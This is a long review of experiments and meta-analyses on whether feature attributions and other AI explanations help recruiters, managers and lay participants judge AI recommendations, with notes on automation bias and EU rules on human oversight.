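The managers rated each dashboard from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including trustworthiness and usefulness. To test their understanding, they also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Random guessing would get about 1.7 of the five right. The table splits the results on understanding by the managers' self-rated AI literacy, which is their ability to understand and assess AI.

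| Explanation added | Average rating (1 to 5) | Correct answers of 5: low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 3.10 → 3.31 | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| "What if?" | 2.81 → 3.10 | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.85 → 3.11 | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

All three explanations raised ratings by a similar amount, but their effects on understanding were very different. Managers at every level of literacy understood the dashboard significantly less well when it showed the ranking criteria, yet they rated it higher. A vendor relying on satisfaction surveys would conclude that all three explanations worked equally well.

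The order of presentation makes the rise in ratings hard to interpret. The plain dashboard always came first, and no group saw it twice. Managers may have rated the second version higher because they were used to the layout, or because they could see what the researchers had added and guessed it was meant to be an improvement. These effects might account for the whole increase of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Familiarity is less likely to explain the drop in understanding, since practice should have improved the answers.

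Understanding clearly improved only among managers with high self-rated literacy who saw the important features, rising from 1.98 to 3.35. Kalff and Simbeck are cautious about this gain. Before seeing any explanation, this group did worse than all the others, including the two other groups with high self-rated literacy, who had seen the same dashboard. The researchers had assigned managers at random, so the groups should have started out about equal. Part of the gain may therefore be a return towards the average.

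The other two groups with high self-rated literacy started at an average of about 2.4. Measured from that baseline, the gain would be roughly one correct answer rather than 1.4. That would still be substantial, and it is the experiment's best evidence in favor of something like an attribution. But it comes from a subgroup of perhaps 45 people, and the experiment found no comparable result for anyone else.

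The literacy scores need the same caution because the managers rated themselves on statements such as "I can explain how AI applications make decisions". On the plain dashboard, managers who rated their literacy as high gave fewer correct answers than those who rated it as low, which Kalff and Simbeck see as a sign of overconfidence. A company that used such a questionnaire to decide which recruiters could handle explanations might well pick the wrong ones.

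The managers never chose an applicant or decided whether to use the software, so the experiment provides evidence about stated trust and understanding, but not about adoption or reliance. The most direct evidence on adoption in hiring still comes from Dargnies and colleagues, whose participants were no more likely to delegate to an algorithm after seeing its equation.

### Explanations and discrimination

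Employers might also want attributions so that recruiters can notice when a model discriminates. If a heatmap shows that a model rejected an applicant because of the word "she", the recruiter can overrule the model. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) examined whether this works. Participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies with the help of AI recommendations, and feature-based explanations highlighted the words behind each recommendation. Some participants saw highlighted words related to gender, and others saw words that seemed relevant to the job.

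In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words related to gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than those of people who saw job-related words.

Suppose a model reads the biography of a woman who works in a hospital and predicts that she is a nurse. If the explanation highlights "she", a reader may suspect a stereotype and change the answer to surgeon. The change may be correct, but the word "she" isn't evidence that the woman is a surgeon, and many women who work in hospitals are nurses. If the explanation highlights "hospital" and "patients" instead, the same prediction looks sound, even if the model made it because of her gender.

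In an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, when the highlighted words seemed relevant to the task, people's reliance on the AI reinforced mistakes that matched gender stereotypes. Explanations changed how fair people thought the AI was, and these perceptions were related to how far people followed it. The explanations did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that feature-based explanations are not a reliable way to make decisions fairer.

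This matters for hiring because a model can discriminate without using any word that refers to gender. It might give a low weight to part-time work, which is more common among women in many countries. An attribution that lists "years of full-time experience" would look professional to a recruiter. To detect this, the employer has to compare the model's results for men and women across many applicants, which a chart about one applicant doesn't show.

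Employers sometimes hope that software will correct a recruiter's prejudice. In *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, Hofeditz, Clausen and colleagues (2022) had 194 people in Germany choose between two applicants at a time on a simulated hiring platform. About two thirds of the participants were students, and nearly a third had experience in HR. The applicants in each pair had the same total number of stars for their qualifications. In the rounds that counted, one of the two belonged to a group that often faces discrimination: someone with a Turkish name for an IT job, an older person for a project management job, or a woman for an accounting job.

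For half of the participants, the platform recommended these applicants. Half of those with recommendations and half of those without also received a text and a diagram explaining the system. This explanation described the selection process in general but gave no reasons for recommending any particular applicant, so it was not an attribution. It also included reassurances that experts had selected the criteria, that the evaluation was objective, and that the system was meant to encourage more ethical decisions.

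| Average number chosen out of three | No recommendation, no explanation | Explanation only | Recommendation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with Turkish names | 2.11 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 2.43 |
| Older applicants | 1.91 | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.24 |
| Women | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.78 | 1.98 |

Recommendations alone led people to choose more older applicants and more women, and the explanation did not significantly change these effects. The explanation mattered only for applicants with Turkish names. The recommendation made no significant difference for them without an explanation, but with one, people chose on average 2.43 of the three applicants when the platform recommended them and 1.81 when it did not.

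This is the clearest case in these hiring experiments of an explanation making people more willing to follow recommendations. But part of the contrast arises because people who saw the explanation without recommendations chose fewer applicants with Turkish names than people who saw neither. Hofeditz and colleagues did not expect the effect to appear in only one of the three groups, and suggest it may depend on the task. Their design can't separate the effect of the task from that of the applicants, because every applicant with a Turkish name was applying for the IT job. The explanation also told participants that the system aimed for diversity, so they may have realised what the researchers hoped to see.

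A recommendation can push recruiters towards discrimination as easily as away from it. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports that recruiters agreed with biased advice at a very high rate. They would probably have made some of the same choices without the AI, but if the AI caused even a fraction of that agreement, the employer has a serious problem.

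### Warnings instead of explanations

An employer could also warn recruiters that the software makes mistakes. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested such a warning in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*. "Automation bias" means accepting a system's recommendation without thinking about it. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a mock AI dashboard to pick the five best of ten applicants, first for a marketing job and then for a job in social services.

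The researchers had built three mistakes into each ranking. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the mistakes only by opening an applicant's details.

Participants who had read the warning checked more. In the first task, they opened about 15 of the most detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. They also rated their decisions higher afterwards (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5). But they did not choose significantly better applicants. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since participants picked more than four of the five right applicants on average.

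The experiment also tested a simple breakdown of the score. Some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. These ratings did not show how much each area had contributed to the ranking. In the first task, people with the three ratings spent longer on the overview page (181 seconds versus 106). They did not open more of the applicants' details or make better choices.

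Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, appear to have analysed the same 93 people and tracked their clicks. Participants paid most attention to the applicants whom the AI had ranked first. In 31 of the 186 selections, they opened no details about any applicant, and all 31 contained mistakes. Participants who divided their attention about evenly among the applicants tended to make better choices. They may simply have been more careful, so requiring everyone to open every file might not have the same benefit.

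Explanations may also have a different effect when combined with warnings. Gao, Xu and Liu have announced an experiment that combines rich or brief explanations with a warning about bias in AI hiring. They plan to measure whether participants detect the bias and whether participants become complacent, but have not yet reported results.

### What European law requires

European law relies heavily on the person who reviews the recommendation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. For hiring, Kupfer and colleagues interpret this to mean that a human has to review the AI's recommendation actively, not merely approve it. The 31 selections made without opening any file would hardly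 meet that standard.

Kupfer and colleagues also tested whether knowing the law makes people more careful. They told a third group of participants about Article 22 and said that they were responsible for the decision and would have to justify it afterwards. These participants reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the control group or choose better applicants. Recruiters have more at stake than students in a computer room, so the reminder might affect them more. Still, an employer can't assume that an on-screen reminder of legal responsibility will produce a genuine review.

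Under the GDPR, applicants subject to a solely automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. An attribution might help an employer answer such a request, although the regulation does not prescribe a method. An explanation can satisfy the applicant's right to information without making the recruiter better at finding mistakes.

The EU's AI Act goes further on the recruiter's side by classifying AI systems for selecting applicants as high-risk and requiring that people be able to oversee them. Under Article 14, these people must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. An attribution could help them interpret the output. The experiments by Cecil and colleagues give little reason to think it would secure the other two abilities, because participants were free to overrule every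 verdict and still followed more than a third of the wrong ones.

Human oversight also becomes harder when AI affects more than a single score. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), based on interviews with 22 recruiting professionals, describes generative AI as subtly influencing recruiters' control over everyday work and even over individual hiring decisions. If a recruiter uses it to write the job advertisement and summarise the CVs, for example, it has shaped the choice before any recommendation appears, and an attribution for the final score would not show that influence.

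The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which applies to hiring systems, and 2 August 2028. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions already apply, so an employer whose software rejects applicants without human review must deal with those limits now.

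## Do attributions help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones?

The AI Act expects recruiters to disregard wrong scores, but they can do so only if they notice that the scores are wrong. An attribution shows what a score depended on. LIME and SHAP compute it from the candidate's file and the model, so it adds no evidence about the candidate beyond what the file and the model already provide.

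### What an attribution can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from such an explanation. This imaginary person knows how often each combination of file and prediction goes with each outcome, and always takes the action with the best expected result. Let $X$ be the file, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Z$ the explanation, and let $R$ be the average score that the ideal decision-maker achieves with the information in the subscript. Since $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ completely determine $Z$,

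$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

If the file includes everything the model uses, the prediction adds nothing either, because the ideal decision-maker would do just as well with the file alone.

No one reads a CV like this, but the theorem narrows down how an attribution could help a real recruiter. It can draw their attention to something they overlooked in the file, or it can show them how the model treated a feature. The second should help most when the recruiter has information the model lacks. Suppose a bar shows that a two-year gap in the CV lowered the candidate's score by 15 points, and the recruiter knows that the candidate spent those years caring for a parent. The recruiter then has a reason to give the score less weight.

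The same reasoning limits how much any explanation can improve accuracy. Suppose half of all candidates turn out well, so a recruiter who ignored the files and treated everyone alike would be right 50% of the time. If the best possible use of the files would give 70%, and the recruiter already reaches 66% with the model's score, an attribution can add at most four percentage points, unless the recruiter also knows things that are not in the files. If the files hardly predict performance, no attribution can help much.

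Guo and colleagues illustrate this with hospital data on chest X-rays. A physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and not ordering one always scores 0.5. Using the patient's data perfectly would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best average score possible when treating every patient the same. On their own, LIME and SHAP conveyed less useful information than similar past cases did, and every type of explanation conveyed far less than the full data, so the physician would still have to study the X-ray.

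An explanation may also point out something people already know. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) therefore measures only the gain beyond the information that people's decisions already reflect, both in single cases and on average.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In one of their examples, a program says that a maze has a way out. Without help, checking this means solving the maze, but if the program also draws a path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, that path is wrong, although another one may exist. Similarly, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Einstein was born.

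An attribution seldom shows whether a prediction is correct. Fok and Weld imagine a film review that starts by praising the special effects and ends in disappointment. A model that wrongly classifies the review as positive may highlight the praise, and the explanation looks reassuring because the review does contain that praise. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who distrusts the explanation may then reject a correct answer. Even a reader who spots the bad reason and knows the answer may still be correct has to solve the problem from scratch to check it.

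To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three, people had also achieved it with just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Twenty of the 29 results came from attributions or similar displays of feature importance, and they judged that none of these allowed checking.

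The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, knowing the results. It is also hard for a person and an AI together to outperform each of them alone, and an explanation could help people catch mistakes without achieving that. The heatmaps that Senoner and colleagues later tested at Siemens fit the theory quite well, though, because they were attributions that workers could check.

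Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help even if it doesn't let people verify the prediction, because of how it relates to the prediction and to the rest of the file. Even a statement of the model's overall accuracy, which doesn't verify any single answer, can prompt people to use their own knowledge when the model is unreliable. The bar for the two-year gap likewise shows the recruiter where the model may have gone wrong, although it doesn't show that the candidate will do well. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose a serious flaw in this way, but think this is rare.

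In hiring and lending, there are also some mistakes that no one could detect when making the decision. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical files, for whom a model makes the same prediction. One defaults and the other repays, and a loan officer could not have told from the files which prediction was wrong. Fok and Weld therefore object to calling reliance appropriate only if the prediction turns out to be right. They would instead judge reliance by whether people follow the model when it is more likely than they are to be right. This standard is fairer to the loan officer but harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how well the person would have judged that kind of case alone.

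### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or just its output.

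In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw a formula with only two features were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they did not follow its predictions on ordinary apartments more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features, even though the model's estimates were better than their own. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the two inflated predictions.

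The researchers had not expected this and suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartments. Their later experiments support that explanation. People who saw the formula corrected the mistakes better when they estimated a price before seeing the model. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

A list of coefficients is not an attribution, and the participants were lay people, who earned a flat $2.50 in the first experiment. But a SHAP chart, like such a list, puts a column of numbers beside the facts of the case. An explanation can help by drawing attention to something overlooked, but in this experiment it seems to have distracted participants.

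### Highlighted words

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) put attributions to a harder test by comparing them with a display of the model's confidence. Participants judged, among other things, whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Some also saw the words that had influenced the model, either for its preferred answer or for both answers, and others saw explanations written by an expert. The team included Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors.

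When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data on reviews, they found that the explanations changed accuracy by between minus two and plus one percentage points. The likely reason they found is that people's own judgements already reflected almost all the information in the explanations, presumably because most readers can tell whether a book review is favourable. They point out that a pilot without explanations would have been enough to predict the disappointing result.

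They got a very different result for an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) on fake hotel reviews, which people find hard to spot.

| What participants saw with the prediction | Gain in accuracy over the prediction alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 points (7 to 13) |
| Similar reviews | 8 points (4 to 11) |
| Words highlighted at random | 7 points (3 to 10) |

People who saw random words highlighted gained almost as much as the ten points gained by those who saw LIME highlights, even though random words can't help anyone tell a right prediction from a wrong one. According to Fok and Weld, the AI in this and several similar experiments was much better at the task than the participants. Anything that made people follow it more often would therefore have made them more accurate. This may explain most of the benefit of the LIME highlights.

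### Effort and examples

People may accept a wrong answer because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort, rather than because they find it persuasive. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) develops this idea using mazes that people solved with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when a highlighted path made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve. Participants seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the ease of deferring to the AI.

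If this is right, a bar chart of feature attributions is unlikely to reduce recruiters' overreliance, because accepting or ignoring the score is much easier than working out whether each feature should count as much as it does.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that feature-based explanations had made people more likely to follow wrong predictions in several earlier experiments, including the one by Bansal and colleagues. To look more closely at how people decide, they asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying short biographies. They compared attributions with examples, which were displayed as two similar cases with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

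Participants did no better with attributions than without any AI, and the attributions left them relying too much on wrong predictions. With examples, they followed fewer wrong predictions and did better than either people or the model alone.

Participants' comments suggest why. Some overrode the model because they already had a strong view of the answer, and others because the attribution gave weight to a feature they thought should not matter. Examples gave them another reason to override it, because a similar case that the model had got wrong suggested its prediction might be unreliable. Examples also fitted participants' natural way of forming an opinion better than attributions did, and attributions tended to disrupt that process.

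The theorem by Guo and colleagues helps explain this difference. An example can include the true outcome of a case, which an attribution never does. It therefore gives a reader who doesn't already know how such cases turn out evidence about the world as well as about the model. A recruiter might learn more from how two similar people the company hired did in the job than from a chart of the candidate's features.

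However, 26 people are very few for a comparison of accuracy, and Chen and colleagues describe that part of their study as exploratory. Nearly three quarters of the participants often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts, and Chen and colleagues note that thinking aloud may also have made participants concentrate more than usual. If anything, these conditions should have made attributions look more useful. Examples also don't always work better than attributions, which supported appropriate reliance more effectively in an experiment by Wang and Yin that Chen and colleagues discuss.

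### Two recent experiments with SHAP

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The model, a random forest, was right 98% of the time in tests, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of its advice in the experiment was wrong.

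On average, participants corrected 0.6 wrong answers after seeing right advice and abandoned 1.0 right answers after seeing wrong advice. The AI therefore made them slightly less accurate than they would have been alone.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects on how often people follow an AI's wrong advice. Among people who thought the AI equally competent and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent followed less wrong advice. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible, and these views went with following more wrong advice. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent gave up more right answers.

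The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but not the feeling of transparency. People answered the questions after finishing the task, so those who had deferred to the AI may have rated it more favorably to justify their choice. The direct comparison between the two groups shows a much weaker relationship, with seeing SHAP having a correlation of 0.105 with the number of right answers people abandoned and 0.039 with the number of wrong answers they corrected. With 200 participants, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The experiment does not show that attributions did harm, though it suggests a plausible way they could.

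Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared SHAP with three other kinds of explanation. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in tests, which was 83%. Four more groups saw all this together with an explanation:

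- a bar chart of SHAP values;
- three similar applications;
- an if-then rule that led to the prediction;
- three counterfactuals, altered versions of the application with the opposite prediction.

Cau and Spano expected the SHAP group to make the most accurate decisions, but could not confirm this. SHAP and counterfactuals were both associated with somewhat higher accuracy, but neither result (p = 0.035 and 0.015, respectively) met the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set to account for testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between the six groups also found no significant differences. They nevertheless present counterfactuals as improving accuracy, based partly on analyses they ran after seeing the main results, so this claim is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

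Participants found SHAP easier to understand than the counterfactuals, so an explanation can seem clear without leading to better decisions. Ten also said they needed to know more about why the attributes had those weights.

Showing similar applications made no measurable difference in Cau and Spano's study, unlike the examples in the study by Chen and colleagues. This may be because Cau and Spano showed only what the AI had predicted for the similar applicants, while Chen and colleagues also showed the correct answers. A loan officer who sees that the AI would have rejected three similar people learns that the AI is consistent, but not whether those people would have repaid.

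### The pooled evidence

A single experiment with a few dozen people in each group could easily miss a modest benefit, so researchers have combined experiments in meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine papers, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27. Both measured how accurately people classified cases. They compared people given AI advice with explanations to people working without AI, and also to people given the same kind of advice without explanations. The second comparison shows what the explanations add.

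| Meta-analysis | Explained AI against no AI | Explained AI against unexplained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would be about six points and an effect of 0.09 about one. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the prediction, but a vendor who quotes the left-hand column credits it to the explanation.

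Guo and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), which covers 370 results on decisions people made with AI. About half of the results involved explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

Haag also compared each of three types of explanation with unexplained AI. Attributions had a very small effect of 0.11 (interval 0.02 to 0.19), which is the best available average for them. The effect was 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between the types were well within chance.

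Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers excluded participants after the experiment began or did not explain how they assigned people to groups.

| Risk of bias | Effect of explained against unexplained AI |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, and the differences between the three risk groups are statistically significant. The estimate of 0.28 for the high-risk group is uncertain, because Haag rated only four of the 33 studies as high-risk. The effect in the low-risk studies is not distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, just short of statistical significance. In the comparison with no AI, however, the low-risk studies reported the larger benefit.

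Effects can also vary widely around an average. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in a new setting could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, a range that includes substantial harm and substantial benefit. They also counted displays of the AI's confidence as explanations, so their figures don't only cover methods like LIME. Results varied less in Haag's later, larger collection, and most of that variation came from five unusual results.

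Neither meta-analysis shows whether people became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, because both pooled the accuracy of final decisions. That accuracy can rise just because people follow a good model more often, as in the 100-case example and probably in the experiment with random highlights. The average gain was only about one percentage point, and some of it may have come from following the model more often, so any improvement in spotting mistakes is probably small.

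### What else might reduce overreliance?

Researchers have tried several other ways of making people more selective. One is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own decision first or by hiding the AI's advice until they request it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such features in *To Trust or to Think*, in which people, with advice from a simulated AI, changed the ingredients of a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. According to Chen and colleagues, these features helped people rely on explained advice more appropriately, but people liked using the system less.

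A feature that makes recruiters more careful may also make them like the product less, which would lower the vendor's satisfaction scores. Cau and Spano also report that people who enjoy demanding thinking generally did better in the meal experiment than those who don't, although they too trusted the interrupting versions less than ordinary explanations. An employer therefore can't assume that the recruiters who most need to slow down will benefit most.

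Asking people to answer first does not, on its own, reliably help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. It seemed to help people notice the odd apartments in New York, but the participants who estimated the value of cars also answered first and still abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Cau and Spano cite warnings from several studies that the method's apparent gains may come from people agreeing with the AI more, including when it is wrong.

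A simpler approach is to show the AI's confidence. In the loan experiment, the odds that people agreed with a prediction more than tripled when the AI's confidence was high (68% to 85%) rather than low (9% to 43%). People also found the high-confidence cases easier. But confidence was no guide to accuracy in the eight applications they saw, where the AI was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. Agreeing more with confident predictions is sensible only when they are more often right. Cau and Spano had deliberately included more mistakes than the model usually makes, so these results don't describe its normal performance.

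A company can test a confidence score before showing it to staff by checking, for example, that about 80% of past predictions made with 80% confidence were correct. Even a score that passes this test may not improve decisions. In an income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020), which Cau and Spano summarise, people followed confident predictions more often but did not become measurably more accurate.

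The most promising idea for managers may be to tell them what information the model uses. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three demand-forecasting experiments from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). People tended to combine their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had information that the algorithm lacked. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this "naive advice weighting".

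Suppose a sales manager expects 200 orders, the model predicts 300, and the manager always forecasts the midpoint, 250. If the manager expects 200 because a large customer has just cancelled, and the model has no data on cancellations, 250 is too high. If the manager only has a hunch, 250 is probably too low. A manager who always compromises this way gives the model too much weight when they have information it lacks and too little when they don't.

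Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses reduced this problem. A manager who reads that the model uses past sales, prices and the season can work out that the cancellation is missing and adjust the forecast for it. The list is the same for every forecast and doesn't require LIME or SHAP. An attribution chart usually names only the few inputs that mattered most for the prediction. If cancellations are not on the chart, the manager can't tell whether the model gave them little weight or doesn't use them at all.

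## Why would an explanation change someone's willingness to follow a model?

Telling a sales manager which inputs a model uses helps because the manager learns something about the model. People who recommend feature attributions usually assume that attributions work the same way. But a bar chart of attributions could also persuade a manager just by looking professional or giving a false sense of understanding. It could change what the manager believes about sales, which may make them trust the model's forecasts more or less. Some managers may prefer not to look at the chart at all.

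### Learning how the model works

If attributions work by helping people understand the model, people who see them should get better at predicting what it will do. They should then follow it more, provided they approve of what they have learned.

Jalali and colleagues tested the first step with 46 people who had experience in machine learning or data science. Each saw either LIME or SHAP explanations of a neural network that classified Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. The researchers replaced the names of the five features, such as the crime rate, with F1 to F5, because people in a trial run had read their own views about crime into the charts.

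After studying three explained cases, participants guessed what the model would predict for two new homes. They were right in 35 of 92 attempts and said they did not know in another 14. Random guessing would have produced about 31 right answers. The task was hard because the model had misclassified both homes. After seeing more explained cases, including some of the model's mistakes, participants were right 54 times. However, they were guessing about the same two homes, so part of the gain may have come from having a second attempt.

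In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how lay people read attributions. They listened to 20 students thinking aloud, then tested 335 people online, excluding another 165 who failed a simple comprehension check. Participants saw five features of a wine, a person or a patch of forest, and guessed how a model would classify it. Some also saw an attribution with bars for and against each answer, some saw only each feature's importance, and some saw no explanation.

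The students who saw attributions all roughly added up the bars and chose the side with the larger total. This method works without knowing why alcohol or acidity affects the model's prediction. It would be of little use to a manager, who already has that prediction on the screen.

People who had practised with explanations generally predicted the model's output better than those who had never seen one, even after the explanations were gone. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimate that, without the attributions to look at, only 32% to 65% of those trained on them still tried to add up the features' contributions from memory, depending on the data set. The rest relied on a few features that seemed to matter.

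Neither study measured whether people became more willing to follow the model, and other experiments give little reason to expect that they would. People who saw the two-feature formula for apartment prices understood the model best but did not follow it more closely. Students who learned the spare-parts rule followed it less.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) has a more encouraging result, though for counterfactual explanations rather than feature attributions. People who saw counterfactuals with a range of values relied on the AI significantly more than people who saw no explanation. The increase was not significant for counterfactuals with a single value. When the researchers hid important features of the case, the benefit disappeared because people in every group relied on the AI most of the time. Someone with little information of their own may follow a model whether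 or not they understand it.

### Explanations without content

An explanation may also work by making the model seem competent. If so, the explanation's content hardly matters, and a placebo explanation should work about as well as a real one.

The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. With the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, almost as many as when the researcher claimed to be in a rush (94%). The empty reason no longer helped when the request was for twenty pages, so the result may not apply to hiring.

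In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the experiment to a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second saw placebo explanations, such as the statement that the app needed her details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". A third read how the app supposedly calculated calories and nutritional values, and saw a level of certainty for each recommendation.

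| Number of people, out of 10 in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Placebo explanations seem to have raised stated trust about as much as real ones did, and to have made some people follow a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected. But with ten people in each group, the difference in how many people chose the salad could be chance. The placebo also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to this promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

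A larger experiment found no such effect on behaviour. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023), 80 people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a simulated AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw a justification for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

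People switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them, whether or not they were given justifications. Seven of the 40 people given justifications switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. Those given justifications reported slightly more trust, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire and the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody commented that some justifications mentioned the singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly had no access to the music. Participants had already committed to an answer, which may have made any explanation unlikely to change their minds.

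*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a stricter placebo, a written explanation that looked just like the real one but described a different case. Everyone saw SHAP values while judging how large a model's error was, and some also read either the real explanation or the placebo. Accuracy was 45.0% with SHAP values alone, 45.8% with the placebo and 47.9% with the real explanation, and these differences were well within chance. Average confidence was 3.81 with SHAP values alone, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real explanation. The increase with the placebo fell just short of statistical significance, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two texts.

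#### Placebo bar charts

Those placebos were all sentences, but Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used random bar charts in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. In each of ten rounds, 796 crowd workers saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of the same New York Airbnb listing, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

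| Bars shown | Right choices, smaller set of features | Right choices, larger set with many empty values |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Coefficients of a ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
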